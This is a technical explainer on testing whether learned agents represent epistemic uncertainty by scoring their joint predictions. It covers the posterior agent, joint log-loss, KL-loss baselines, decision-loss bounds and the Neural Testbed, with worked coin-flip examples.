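# Measuring whether learned agents represent epistemic uncertainty about their environment

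## Ignorance of the environment, and why single predictions do not show it

Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the process behind an outcome, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even for someone who knew that process completely. For example, a few hundred flips of a coin with unknown bias are enough to estimate the bias closely, but the next flip will usually still be uncertain. Someone predicting the first flip faces both kinds of uncertainty, and a single probability for heads does not separate them.

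The same thing happens in machine learning. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) describes a model that reads an X-ray and gives a 50% probability that the bone needs a cast. The scan may be ambiguous, so that good doctors would split evenly over it. Or the answer may be clear to a doctor, but the model can't distinguish scans that clearly call for a cast from scans that clearly don't. More training might help in the second case, but not in the first.

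There are many methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty in learned systems. Some train an ensemble of networks and treat their disagreement as a sign of ignorance; others keep a probability distribution over a network's weights. It is hard to test whether the resulting estimates are any good, because test data contain outcomes but don't show how uncertain a system should have been. Around 2021, a group at DeepMind proposed addressing this by asking systems for the joint probability of several outcomes.

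### The set-up

Two papers from that group use the same formal framework. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) is mostly theory, and *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) introduces an open-source benchmark. An input x might be an image, with its label as the outcome y, or the choice of which coin to flip, with the way the coin lands as the outcome. The *environment*, written 𝓔, is the conditional distribution that produces an outcome from an input, so 𝓔(y|x) is the probability of outcome y given input x.

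The setup so far is ordinary supervised learning. Less commonly, we also treat the environment itself as a random variable, with a prior distribution that specifies which environments are possible and how probable each one is. In practice there is usually just one environment, and it was not drawn from a distribution, so the prior is a modelling choice. It is useful because it lets us quantify ignorance. If the prior puts weight on many environments and the data have not ruled them out, there is more to learn about the environment, and probability theory determines how much.

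In one round of the problem, we draw an environment from the prior and T inputs at random. The environment produces an outcome for each input, and these T pairs are the training data, D. We then train an agent on D. An *agent* is a learning algorithm together with the predictions it makes after training, and it need not take any actions. It has access only to the data, never to the environment itself. Finally, we give the agent τ new inputs, and it outputs probabilities for their outcomes.

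If τ is one, the answer is a *marginal prediction*, a probability distribution over the outcome at one input. If τ is larger, the answer is a *joint prediction*, which assigns a probability to every combination of outcomes at the τ inputs. The number τ is the *order* of the prediction. A joint prediction for ten yes-or-no outcomes consists of 1,024 probabilities that add up to one.

Someone who knew the environment could write down a joint prediction by plain multiplication, since the outcomes are independent given the environment. An agent that has only the data cannot do this. The best it can do is to work out by Bayes' rule how probable each environment is in light of the data, and to average the product over all of them:

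P̄(y₁, …, y_τ) = E[ 𝓔(y₁|x₁) × … × 𝓔(y_τ|x_τ) | D ]

*Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) calls the ideal agent that predicts in this way the *posterior agent*. No agent that learns about the environment only from the training data comes closer, on average, to the predictions of someone who knows the environment, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Wen and colleagues call the posterior agent's prediction the result of perfect inference. Computing it is infeasible for any interesting environment, so real agents approximate it.

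In that formula, the posterior agent multiplies first and then averages. The order matters because an average of products generally differs from a product of averages. Outcomes that are independent given the environment become dependent for someone who does not know it, because each outcome carries some information about the environment that also produces the others.

### Two coins

Osband and colleagues open the Testbed paper with a simple example of why single predictions do not show ignorance of the environment. An agent knows that one coin is fair. The other coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Before seeing either coin land, the agent should give heads a probability of 1/2 for both.

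| Event | Fair coin | One-sided coin |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on a single flip | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heads, then heads | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Heads, then tails | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tails, then heads | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tails, then tails | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the right-hand column, the coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, each with probability one half. Two heads are certain in the first case and impossible in the second, so their overall probability is 0.5. A mixed pair is impossible in both cases.

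The uncertainty about the fair coin is all aleatoric, and the uncertainty about the one-sided coin is all epistemic, since a single flip removes it permanently. The usual information-theoretic decomposition gives the same result. It splits the entropy of a marginal prediction into the average entropy that would remain for someone who knew the environment, plus the mutual information between the environment and the outcome. Both coins start with one bit of entropy, which is all remaining entropy for the fair coin and all mutual information for the one-sided coin. But computing this split requires the whole distribution over environments, which the marginal prediction does not preserve. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in their survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, say that epistemic uncertainty is "averaged out" at this step.

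The table also gives conditional predictions. If the first flip lands heads, the probability of heads on the second stays at 0.5 for the fair coin and rises to 1 for the one-sided coin. By Bayes' rule, every joint prediction contains such conditional predictions, so it shows how later predictions should change once earlier outcomes are known. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that predicts 50:50 for whether a person will label a drawing a rabbit or a duck. The drawing is ambiguous if learning one person's label would not change the prediction for the next person's, whereas the network lacked data if one label would settle all the others.

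The same is true when the odds are uneven. Wen and colleagues use a coin with a two-thirds chance of heads. One agent treats the chance as exactly 2/3 on every flip. Another assigns probability 2/3 to the coin always landing heads and 1/3 to it always landing tails. Both give the same prediction for any single flip, but the first gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second gives it 1 in 3.

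### What a pair of outcomes adds

The coins are an extreme case of something general. Let p be the unknown chance of heads, and treat it as a random variable whose distribution is the agent's belief about the coin ("belief" is shorthand for the weights that the agent's predictions put on the possible values of p). Write m for the mean of p and v for its variance. The probability of heads on one flip is m, and no other feature of the distribution enters into it. Given p, two flips both land heads with probability p × p. Averaging over p gives

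P(two heads) = E[p²] = m² + v

because a variance is the mean of the square minus the square of the mean. The probability of two tails is (1 − m)² + v by the same argument, and each of the two mixed pairs gets m(1 − m) − v. Uncertainty about p therefore shifts probability from mixed pairs to matching pairs, and the size of the shift is exactly the variance. For the fair coin v is 0. For the one-sided coin v is 0.25, which is the most that any distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 can have. (*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) also treats an even split between "always heads" and "always tails" as the case where epistemic uncertainty should be highest.)

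Most beliefs lie somewhere in between, and for these the identity shows the effect of learning. If an ideal Bayesian agent starts with every value of p equally probable, m is 1/2, v is 1/12 and the probability of two heads is 1/3. After the agent sees ten heads and ten tails, the mean is still 1/2, but the variance drops to about 0.011 and the probability of two heads falls to 0.261. After 500 heads and 500 tails, that probability is 0.2502, practically the same as for a fair coin. The marginal prediction is 0.5 at every stage, so it does not show that the agent has learned anything from the flips.

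Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn the same relation into a training method. They train a model to predict pairs of independent answers to one query, and compare the probability that the model gives to an answer y with the probability that it gives to y after seeing y once already. Their estimate of the epistemic variance is

P(y) × ( P(y again, given y) − P(y) )

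which comes to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 for the one-sided coin and to zero for the fair one. The title refers to a student peeking at a neighbour's answer, which helps only a student who does not know the answer. They prove that if the model's pair predictions are calibrated, this quantity equals the variance of the true probability across the inputs that the model fails to tell apart. The condition is a serious one, though it is a condition on predictions, and paired data can check it.

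Pairs of flips determine only the mean and variance of p, and distributions that share both can still differ. An agent that spreads its belief evenly over all values of p and one that splits it equally between 0.211 and 0.789 give (up to rounding) the same probability to every sequence of one, two or three flips. Their predictions first differ at four flips, where the probability of all heads is 0.200 for the even spread and 0.194 for the split. In general, τ flips of one coin determine the first τ moments of the belief about p, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^τ. Ahdritz and colleagues prove a version of this for trained models, in which k labels per input yield good estimates of the first k moments.

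Predicting outcomes at two different inputs is much like predicting two flips of one coin, with a covariance in place of the variance. If two coins have unknown chances of heads p and q, the probability that both land heads is the mean of p times the mean of q, plus the covariance of p and q. Joint predictions at different inputs show whether the agent treats its ignorance about the two inputs as related.

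### What "representing" uncertainty means

In the sense that these tests can check, an agent represents epistemic uncertainty to the extent that its joint predictions match those of the posterior agent trained on the same data. This definition concerns only the agent's predictions, not its internals. Osband and colleagues emphasize that they can therefore compare agents without having to worry "is XYZ Bayesian?"

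An ordinary neural network outputs one set of class probabilities per input, and the obvious way to get a joint prediction is to multiply them. That amounts to a belief with zero variance, regardless of what the network has learned. The network's output may well change when it is retrained on one more flip, but its joint prediction contains no forecast of that change. An ensemble averages the product over its members, so disagreement among members appears as dependence between outcomes. But ensembles can also fail to represent epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that in one training regime, where the training objective determines a single predictor, the members' disagreement shrinks to zero while the epistemic uncertainty does not change.

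Expressing more uncertainty is not always better, either. An agent that treats every coin as one-sided gives probability zero to heads followed by tails, but a fair coin produces that sequence a quarter of the time. Whether the agent is right depends on the prior over environments. Any judgment that an agent represents its uncertainty well is therefore relative to a prior, and someone who rejects that prior can reasonably reject the judgment.

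Young mainly criticizes the definition of epistemic uncertainty. He uses a counterexample with two inputs to show that uncertainty from not knowing the environment is not the same as uncertainty that more data can reduce. At input 0, every outcome is a fair coin flip. At input 1, the outcome is always the same, either heads or tails with equal probability. If all the training data come from input 0, no amount of it reduces the uncertainty about input 1, although one observation at input 1 would eliminate it. Whether uncertainty is reducible thus depends on which data one can collect. The objection is sound against anyone who defines epistemic uncertainty by whether it shrinks as the training set grows. It is weaker against a test of joint predictions, because the posterior agent in Young's example assigns probability 0.5 to two heads at input 1 however large the training set, and an agent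 that assigns 0.25 is wrong.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that machine-learning papers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several distinct quantities, and often confuse a model's beliefs with the process that generates the data. Stating the prior and comparing predictions avoids much of this confusion, though having to state a prior is a drawback.

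### Why accuracy and calibration leave it untested

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the agent's most probable outcome is the one that occurs. Calibration measures whether, for example, outcomes to which the agent gives a 70% probability occur 70% of the time. Both compare the agent's marginal predictions with outcomes one at a time, so two agents with identical marginal predictions get identical scores.

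In a set of a thousand coins, each coin always lands on the same side, heads for about half of them and tails for the rest. An agent that wrongly believes every coin is fair predicts a 50% chance of heads on each coin's first flip. So does an agent that knows the coins are one-sided but not which side each lands on. About 500 of the first flips come up heads, so both agents are calibrated. A second flip of each coin distinguishes the agents, because it always matches the first, and the agent that believed the coins were fair gave a match a probability of only one half. Ahdritz and colleagues reach the same conclusion for X-rays. If each scan has one label and no scan is repeated, scans that are half clearly positive and half clearly negative can't be told apart from ambiguous ones. A second label from an independent doctor separates the two kinds of scan, because the doctors always agree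 on clear ones.

A model can be calibrated and still know very little. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives the example of a language model that ignores its context and always predicts the overall frequency of each token (a word or piece of a word), which makes it fully calibrated but nearly useless.

Log-loss on single outcomes, the usual training objective, would expose such a model if there were a better-informed model to compare it with, since the better-informed model would score lower. Johnson and colleagues point out that without one the score is hard to interpret, because nobody generally knows how much of the loss is noise that no model could remove. A high loss also shows at most that an agent is ignorant, not whether its predictions reflect that ignorance. The two agents facing the one-sided coins, for example, have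 exactly the same single-flip log-loss.

The gap in the coin example also appears in trained networks. Osband and colleagues tuned seven kinds of agent on their benchmark, including a plain network and several Bayesian methods. The agents had nearly the same average accuracy (0.790 to 0.796) and calibration error (0.078 to 0.085), but the quality of their joint predictions over ten outcomes varied widely.

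## Scoring a sequence of outcomes

To compare agents by their joint predictions, we need a score. The usual choice extends log-loss from one outcome to several. The tester gives the agent τ inputs, observes the outcomes y₁ to y_τ, and looks up the probability that the agent gave to exactly that combination. The *joint log-loss* is minus the logarithm of this probability:

joint log-loss = −log P̂(y₁, …, y_τ)

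Here P̂ is the agent's joint prediction at the τ test inputs. The loss is zero if the agent was certain of the sequence that occurred, and it grows as the probability the agent assigned to that sequence falls. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, and a sequence assigned a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats. With one test input (order one), the joint log-loss is the ordinary log-loss, or cross-entropy. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues use the joint log-loss only to assess agents after training, and leave the training method to the designer.

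The loss on one sequence depends heavily on luck, so the aim is to estimate its expected value. This is an average over training sets, any randomness in the training, test inputs, outcomes, and environments drawn from the prior. Wen and colleagues point out that the loss on a single test sequence is an unbiased estimate of this average and can be computed without knowing the environment.

Log-loss is a proper scoring rule, which means no prediction has a lower expected loss than the correct probabilities. Squared error is proper too, and Wen and colleagues expect their conclusions about joint predictions to carry over to other scores. Log-loss makes joint scores much easier to analyse because the logarithm turns products into sums.

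### The same two agents on two coins

The one-sided coin shows how the order of the prediction affects the score. The fair-flip agent assumes that the flips are fair and independent. The one-sided agent gives "always heads" and "always tails" a probability of one half each. For a single flip, both agents give the actual outcome a probability of 0.5 and have a loss of 0.69 nats.

Over ten flips, the coin produces either ten heads or ten tails. The fair-flip agent gives whichever sequence occurs a probability of 1 in 1,024 and loses 6.93 nats, while the one-sided agent gives it a probability of one half and still loses only 0.69 nats.

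On a fair coin, the fair-flip agent again loses 6.93 nats over ten flips. The one-sided agent gave probability zero to every sequence containing both heads and tails, so its loss on any such mixed sequence is infinite. Ten flips of a fair coin produce a mixed sequence with probability 1,022/1,024. Even with only two flips, the probability is one half, which makes the expected loss infinite. Scoring at order one doesn't reveal this problem, because the one-sided agent's loss on a fair coin is 0.69 nats, the same as the other agents'.

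The agent would have avoided an infinite loss if it had given even a small weight to the coin being fair. An agent that puts 1% of its weight on a fair coin and splits the rest evenly between always heads and always tails loses 0.70 nats instead of 0.69 on ten flips of a one-sided coin. On a mixed sequence of ten, it loses 11.54 nats, which is 4.61, or log(100), more than the fair-flip agent loses. In general, an agent that gives weight w to a hypothesis loses at most log(1/w) nats more than an agent that was sure of that hypothesis from the start, however long the sequence.

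Infinite losses are also a practical problem. In the Testbed paper, Osband and colleagues prevented them by truncating the probabilities of two simple classifiers, nearest neighbours and random forests, to between 0.01 and 0.99. Neural networks with a softmax output layer give every class some positive probability, so their loss on any one sequence can be huge but not infinite.

### Two baselines under one symbol

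Like the loss on single outcomes, a joint log-loss includes noise that no agent could predict. Ten flips of a fair coin give a joint log-loss of 6.93 nats even for someone who knows that the coin is fair. The *KL-loss* corrects for this by subtracting the expected joint log-loss of a reference predictor that does not depend on the agent. The result is an expected Kullback–Leibler divergence. The papers use two different reference predictors but write the KL-loss with the same symbol in both cases, a bold d with "KL" below and τ above.

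Wen and colleagues subtract the loss of the posterior agent, whose prediction is P̄:

KL-loss from the posterior agent = E[ log P̄(y₁, …, y_τ) − log P̂(y₁, …, y_τ) ]

Osband and colleagues subtract the loss of someone who knows the environment, whose prediction P* is the product of 𝓔(y₁|x₁) to 𝓔(y_τ|x_τ):

KL-loss from the true environment = E[ log P*(y₁, …, y_τ) − log P̂(y₁, …, y_τ) ]

Both versions subtract a term that doesn't depend on the agent, so they rank agents the same way the joint log-loss does. They differ in their lowest possible value, which an agent reaches by predicting perfectly given its data. This value is zero for the KL-loss from the posterior agent and usually above zero for the KL-loss from the true environment.

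Measuring from the true environment is practical because the tester created the simulation and can compute P* by multiplication, whereas computing P̄ requires exact Bayesian inference. Wen and colleagues describe their KL-loss as a conceptual tool for analysis, not a metric that can be applied to data.

The table gives all three scores, in nats, for ten flips of two coins before any training data. Every chance of heads between 0 and 1 is equally probable for the second coin.

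| Score at order ten | One-sided coin, fair-flip agent | One-sided coin, posterior agent | Coin with unknown chance, fair-flip agent | Coin with unknown chance, posterior agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint log-loss | 6.93 | 0.69 | 6.93 | 5.85 |
| KL-loss from the true environment | 6.93 | 0.69 | 1.93 | 0.85 |
| KL-loss from the posterior agent | 6.24 | 0 | 1.08 | 0 |

For the one-sided coin, the joint log-loss equals the KL-loss from the true environment because someone who knows the coin predicts every flip with certainty and so has zero log-loss.

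The difference between two agents' losses is the same in every row, apart from rounding, but the ratio changes. On the coin with an unknown chance, the posterior agent's joint log-loss is 84% of the fair-flip agent's, and its KL-loss from the true environment is 44%. So saying that one agent has "half the loss" of another means little unless the baseline is clear. In the Testbed paper, for example, Osband and colleagues plot each agent's KL-loss from the true environment as a multiple of a plain network's.

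### The floor

The lowest possible KL-loss from the true environment has a simple interpretation. To find it, insert the posterior agent's prediction between the other two:

log (P* / P̂) = log (P* / P̄) + log (P̄ / P̂)

Now take the average of each term. The last one averages to the KL-loss from the posterior agent, which is never negative and is zero when the agent's predictions match the posterior agent's. The middle one does not involve the agent at all. It compares the probability of the outcomes for someone who knows the environment with their probability for someone who has only the training data. The average of that log-ratio is, by definition, the mutual information between the environment and the test outcomes, given the training data and the test inputs. Hence

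KL-loss from the true environment = I(𝓔; y₁, …, y_τ | D, x₁, …, x_τ) + KL-loss from the posterior agent

The derivation assumes the agent learned about the environment only from the training data. An agent that had seen the environment itself could score below this floor.

In their paper on high-order predictions, Osband and colleagues label the mutual-information term "irreducible". An agent can't reduce it with a given training set, but more training data usually shrink it. For the coin with an unknown chance of heads, this floor on the score at order one is 0.19 nats before any flips and 0.02 after ten heads and ten tails. The floor measures the epistemic uncertainty that the training data leave, or at least the part that matters for the test outcomes, so a score above zero is not evidence of a fault in the agent.

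*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives the corresponding identity for a single prediction, in which the mutual information equals a Bayesian predictor's expected log-loss minus that of the best possible prediction. Under squared loss, this difference is the posterior variance of the predictive mean, which for a coin is the variance v of the chance of heads.

### One outcome at a time

Any joint probability is a product of conditional probabilities, so the joint log-loss is a sum:

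−log P̂(y₁, …, y_τ) = −log P̂(y₁) − log P̂(y₂ | y₁) − … − log P̂(y_τ | y₁, …, y_τ₋₁)

By the chain rule of probability, the joint loss is the sum of the losses on a sequence of ordinary predictions, in which the tester reveals each outcome before the agent predicts the next. The one-sided agent loses 0.69 nats on the first flip of a one-sided coin and nothing on the other nine, because the first outcome determines the rest. The fair-flip agent loses 0.69 nats on each of the ten flips. The joint score thus measures how well an agent would learn from the test outcomes.

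Osband and colleagues apply the chain rule to the floor too, writing it as a sum of one-step terms. Each term is the information that the next outcome gives about the environment once the earlier outcomes are known. For the coin with an unknown chance of heads, the term is 0.19 nats on the first flip and 0.14 on the second. By the tenth flip it has fallen to 0.04, because the first nine flips already give a reasonable estimate of that chance. The ten terms add up to the 0.85 nats in the table.

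The sum is clearly less than ten times the first term only because earlier flips help predict later ones. If the test inputs were unrelated, revealing earlier outcomes would not help, and even the posterior agent's score at order ten would be about ten times its score at order one. A joint test on such inputs could still detect an agent that wrongly treats the outcomes as related, but it could not show whether an agent recognizes real relationships.

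The conditional predictions in the sum come from the agent's joint prediction by Bayes' rule. They may differ from the predictions the agent would make after retraining with y₁ added to its training data. *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference* (2022) notes that a model's successive predictions form one consistent joint prediction only if the model updates by Bayes' theorem. For an ordinary network, the two sets of predictions differ because the joint prediction leaves out any effect of retraining. The joint log-loss scores the updating already implicit in the trained agent, so the test requires no retraining between outcomes. It does not measure what the training algorithm could still learn.

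### A quick check on a table of results

For an agent that treats outcomes as independent, the chain-rule sum is especially simple. Each conditional prediction equals the marginal prediction at that input, so the joint log-loss is just the sum of τ single losses. If each test input comes from the same distribution as at order one, then on average

loss at order τ = τ × loss at order one

The inputs need not be independent, and they may repeat. The rule holds for the joint log-loss and for the KL-loss from the true environment, because the reference prediction P* is also a product. It does not hold for the KL-loss from the posterior agent. For example, on the coin with an unknown chance, the fair-flip agent's KL-loss from the posterior agent is zero at order one and 1.08 nats at order ten.

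Readers can use the rule to check published results. A plain network's order-ten loss should be ten times its order-one loss. If another agent's ratio is well below ten, its joint predictions score better than the product of its marginal predictions, so it has captured some real dependence between outcomes. A ratio well above ten means the agent assumes dependence that is mostly wrong.

In the Testbed results of Osband and colleagues, the plain network has a KL-loss of 0.129 at order one. Multiplying by ten gives an expected loss of 1.29 at order ten. The reported value is 1.367, about 6% higher, probably because of sampling noise. Their pseudocode takes τ as an input to each run, so the two figures probably come from different random draws, and they sampled only ten problems per setting. A ratio of 10.5 or 9.5 in such a table is therefore weak evidence of a real departure from ten.

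They tuned each agent's settings to minimize the order-one loss plus one tenth of the order-ten loss. By the same rule, these two terms are equal in expectation for an agent with independent predictions, so the factor of one tenth puts marginal and joint quality on the same scale.

### Very long sequences

As τ grows, the sequence of outcomes reveals the environment, at least where the test inputs fall. The probability that an agent gives to the sequence then depends mainly on how much weight it gave to environments like the one that produced the sequence. Wen and colleagues state the limit for agents that predict by drawing an imagined environment from their beliefs. Such an agent's KL-loss relative to the posterior agent approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true posterior over environments and the agent's beliefs, averaged over training sets. This result assumes that test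 inputs can come from anywhere in the input space, that the agent's beliefs cover every environment the true posterior allows, and that both distributions satisfy some regularity conditions.

Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.6 or 0.4. Given the data, both are equally probable, but the agent gives 0.6 a probability of two thirds. Its KL-loss from the posterior agent is 0.002 nats at order one and 0.017 at order ten. As the order increases, the loss approaches 0.059 nats, the divergence between the even split and the agent's two-to-one split. Scoring a single flip therefore barely detects the mistake, and scoring ten flips gives less than a third of the limiting loss.

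Wen and colleagues give three reasons not to measure the limit directly, even if it is what we care about. One is that it is often infinite for agents that people use. An ensemble puts all its weight on a handful of environments, while the true posterior usually spreads over infinitely many. The earlier belief, split equally between 0.211 and 0.789, can be treated as an ensemble with two members. On the coin with an unknown chance of heads, its KL-loss from the posterior agent is zero up to order three, 0.006 nats at order four and 0.13 at order ten, and it grows without limit after that. In the limit, this agent would score the same as any other finite ensemble, good or bad, but the score at order ten still distinguishes them.

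The KL-loss is finite at every finite τ only if the agent gives nonzero probability to every sequence that can occur. Wen and colleagues omit this condition, but the one-sided agent on a fair coin already has infinite loss at order two.

Their second reason is that the limiting distance requires the true posterior over environments, which is infeasible to compute, while the joint log-loss requires only data. The third is that a finite order is enough for good decisions.

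### How much reward a prediction error can cost

The simplest result behind that last reason is Proposition 2.1 of Wen and colleagues. Someone chooses an action a and receives a reward r that depends on the action and on the τ outcomes. They have only the agent's joint prediction to go on, so they choose the action â with the highest expected reward according to P̂. The proposition bounds how much they lose by not having the posterior agent's prediction:

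E[r(â, y₁, …, y_τ)] ≥ max over a of E[r(a, y₁, …, y_τ)] − √(2 × KL-loss)

The KL-loss here is the one from the posterior agent, at the same order τ. Wen and colleagues call the metric universal because the bound holds for every reward function with values between 0 and 1. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues restate it for a given training set and given test inputs.

The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, by which the absolute differences between two probability distributions sum to at most the square root of twice their Kullback–Leibler divergence. The published argument has a gap in its last step. It bounds the best achievable reward by the reward the agent *expects* from â, then treats that expected reward as the one â actually brings.

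The result survives, though. Let a* be the best action under P̄. The reward lost by choosing â is the sum, over all sequences, of

P̄ × ( r(a*) − r(â) ) = (P̄ − P̂) × ( r(a*) − r(â) ) + P̂ × ( r(a*) − r(â) )

The terms with P̂ alone add up to zero or less, because â is the best action according to P̂. In the remaining terms, the two rewards differ by at most 1, so these terms add up to at most the sum of the absolute differences between P̄ and P̂. Pinsker's inequality then gives the bound for one training set. Averaging over training sets preserves the bound, since the average of square roots is at most the square root of the average.

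The proposition assumes that rewards range over an interval of length 1. If the interval has length R, the possible loss is R times as large. The reward must depend only on the outcomes in the prediction, so a score at order one guarantees nothing about a decision that depends on two outcomes together. The decision's inputs must come from the same distribution as the test inputs, because an average score can hide large errors on rare inputs. The proposition covers only a single choice, not a series of choices in which each action determines what the agent observes next.

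A small bet shows why the order has to match the decision. A player calls two flips of the one-sided coin in advance and wins if exactly one call is right. Calling one heads and one tails always wins, while calling the same side twice always loses. The fair-flip agent gives all four pairs of calls a 50% chance of winning, so a player who relies on it can only pick at random, and wins half the time. Yet the agent's marginal predictions are perfect, so its KL-loss from the posterior agent is zero at order one. At order two the loss is 0.69 nats, and the bound no longer guarantees anything. Osband and colleagues prove a general version of this example with longer sequences of calls, in which an agent with perfect marginal predictions leads to actions no better than random ones.

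The bound is also loose. Guaranteeing a reward within 0.1 of the best achievable requires a KL-loss of at most 0.005 nats, and at 0.5 nats the bound guarantees nothing, because rewards range only from 0 to 1. The proposition also does not work in reverse, because an agent with a large KL-loss can still lead to the best action in a particular problem.

Published scores measure the KL-loss from the true environment, which is at least as large as the KL-loss from the posterior agent, so using them in the formula is safe but gives a weaker guarantee. The plain network's score of 0.129 at order one would guarantee a reward within 0.51 of the best, and its score of 1.367 at order ten would guarantee nothing. Subtracting the floor would tighten both figures, but computing the floor for environments made from random neural networks requires the exact inference that the test was designed to avoid.

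## Running the test on simulated environments

The tester can measure the KL-loss from the true environment only if they can compute that environment's probabilities, so they use a simulated one. In the Neural Testbed of Osband and colleagues, each environment is a random neural network. An earlier version of their paper, *Evaluating Predictive Distributions* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021), contains the main loop of the procedure.

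### One round of the test

The tester first chooses a prior over environments, a distribution of inputs, the number of training pairs T and the order τ. One round then has six steps:

1. Draw an environment from the prior, and T training pairs from that environment.
2. Train a new agent on these pairs, from scratch.
3. Draw one test sequence, τ inputs with their outcomes, from the same environment.
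4. Compute the environment's probability for the test sequence.
5. Estimate the agent's probability for it.
6. Record the logarithm of the environment's probability divided by the agent's.

The tester runs steps 3 to 6 a total of N times with the same environment and trained agent, and runs the whole round J times. The estimated KL-loss is the average of all J × N log ratios.

Step 5 is the hard step. Most agents in the Testbed represent uncertainty by containing many models. In an ensemble, the models are the member networks. Dropout switches off random units of a single network, and each pattern of switched-off units is a different model. The tester draws M models at random from the trained agent, multiplies together the probabilities that each model assigns to the τ outcomes, and averages the M products.

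Suppose an agent contains two equally weighted models, and the test sequence has two outcomes. One model assigns them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the other assigns them 0.3 and 0.4. The products are 0.72 and 0.12, so the agent's probability for the sequence is their average, 0.42. If the environment's probability for the sequence is 0.855, the log ratio is 0.71 nats.

Each sampled model has to predict the whole sequence. If the tester drew a new dropout pattern for every input, the predicted outcomes would be independent. In the example, the agent's probability would fall to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the test would miss whatever the agent has learned about how outcomes are related. A plain network contains only one model, so all M draws are identical and the result is the product of its marginal predictions.

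The expected log ratio can't be negative, but the log ratio for a single sequence can be, because an agent may happen to give that sequence a higher probability than the environment did. If an agent's predictions are close to the environment's, the two probabilities rise and fall together from one sequence to the next, so the ratio cancels much of the random variation in the outcomes.

### The published settings

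The table lists the settings of the Testbed paper and what each one controls.

| Setting | Published value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Two numbers, each from a standard normal distribution | How close together inputs lie, and so how much one outcome reveals about another |
| Outcomes | Two classes | The number of possible sequences (1,024 at order ten) |
| Environments | Random ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 50 units | Which relationships between input and outcome are possible |
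| Temperature | 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 | How noisy the outcomes are |
| Training pairs, T | 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 | How much the agent can learn about the environment |
| Order, τ | 1 and 10 | Whether the score covers marginal or joint predictions |
| Sampled problems, J | 10 for each setting | How well the average covers the prior |
| Test sequences, N | 1,000 for each problem | How precisely the test measures the loss in one environment |
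| Models drawn from the agent, M | 1,000 | How precisely the test measures the agent's probability for a sequence |

A ReLU network consists of units that output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive one unchanged. Osband and colleagues draw its weights with a standard scheme for initializing networks before training, and give the first layer random biases with a variance of 1/2. The biases allow the boundaries between classes to take many shapes. Without them, the network would favour the same class all the way along any straight ray from the origin, so every boundary would consist of such rays.

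The random network has two outputs, one for each class. The Testbed divides both outputs by the temperature and converts the results into probabilities with a softmax. If one output is 0.1 higher than the other, the favoured class has a probability of 0.99995 at temperature 0.01, 0.73 at temperature 0.1 and 0.55 at temperature 0.5. The temperature therefore sets the aleatoric uncertainty, while the number of training pairs determines how much epistemic uncertainty is left. Osband and colleagues compare low temperatures to image recognition, where the label is usually clear, and high temperatures to weather forecasting.

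Three temperatures and seven training sizes give 21 combinations, each with ten problems, so one version of an agent has to be trained 210 times. This takes little compute because the networks are small. Osband and colleagues report that a plain network takes less than three CPU-hours in total for all the simulated problems and a set of real datasets.

The agent also receives a description of how the Testbed generates environments, and its designer can tune the agent separately for each temperature. Without the description, a poor score would be ambiguous, because the agent might have reasoned well from a different prior. Some agents use the description directly. One ensemble adds a fixed random network, called a *prior function*, to each of its members, and Osband and colleagues draw these networks from the same generator as the environments. A good score for that ensemble therefore shows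 only how well it performs with the right prior.

### Why environments and data must change

The posterior agent gets the best possible expected score, even though the tester never computes its prediction. This works because the simulation draws an environment first and then draws data from it. By Bayes' rule, this gives the same distribution of pairs as drawing the data first and then drawing an environment from the posterior given those data. So for any training set, the environment behind it is a random draw from the posterior that an ideal agent would compute. An agent that gives too little weight to some kinds of environment will meet them more often than it expects.

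If the tester uses only one environment, this argument fails, and an overconfident agent can look better than an ideal one. In the earlier example of a coin with an unknown chance of heads, the fair-flip agent ignores its training data, while the posterior agent updates on ten training flips. The table gives their KL-losses from the true environment at order ten, in nats, averaged over many training sets.

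| Test environment | Fair-flip agent | Posterior agent |
|---|---|---|
| One coin, which happens to be fair | 0 | 0.30 |
| A new coin from the prior in each round | 1.93 | 0.29 |

The stubborn agent gets a perfect score on the fair coin, but only by luck. Testing it on that coin alone can't reveal this, even with new training sets, because the agent ignores them. Testing it on coins with different biases would show that its certainty was unjustified.

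Each round also needs new training data. Three flips of a fair coin all land on the same side a quarter of the time. After three heads, the posterior agent gives the next head a probability of 4/5, which is the right response to misleading data but scores badly on a fair coin. Averaging over training sets weights such accidents by how often they happen. Each training set has to come from the same environment as the test outcomes, since an agent can't learn about one coin from flips of an unrelated one.

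If researchers keep adjusting their methods to a few standard datasets, the methods may end up suiting little else. Osband and colleagues point out that resampling also avoids this problem, because the Testbed can generate independent data for every run. Designers can still adapt their agents to the generator itself, for example to random networks with two hidden layers.

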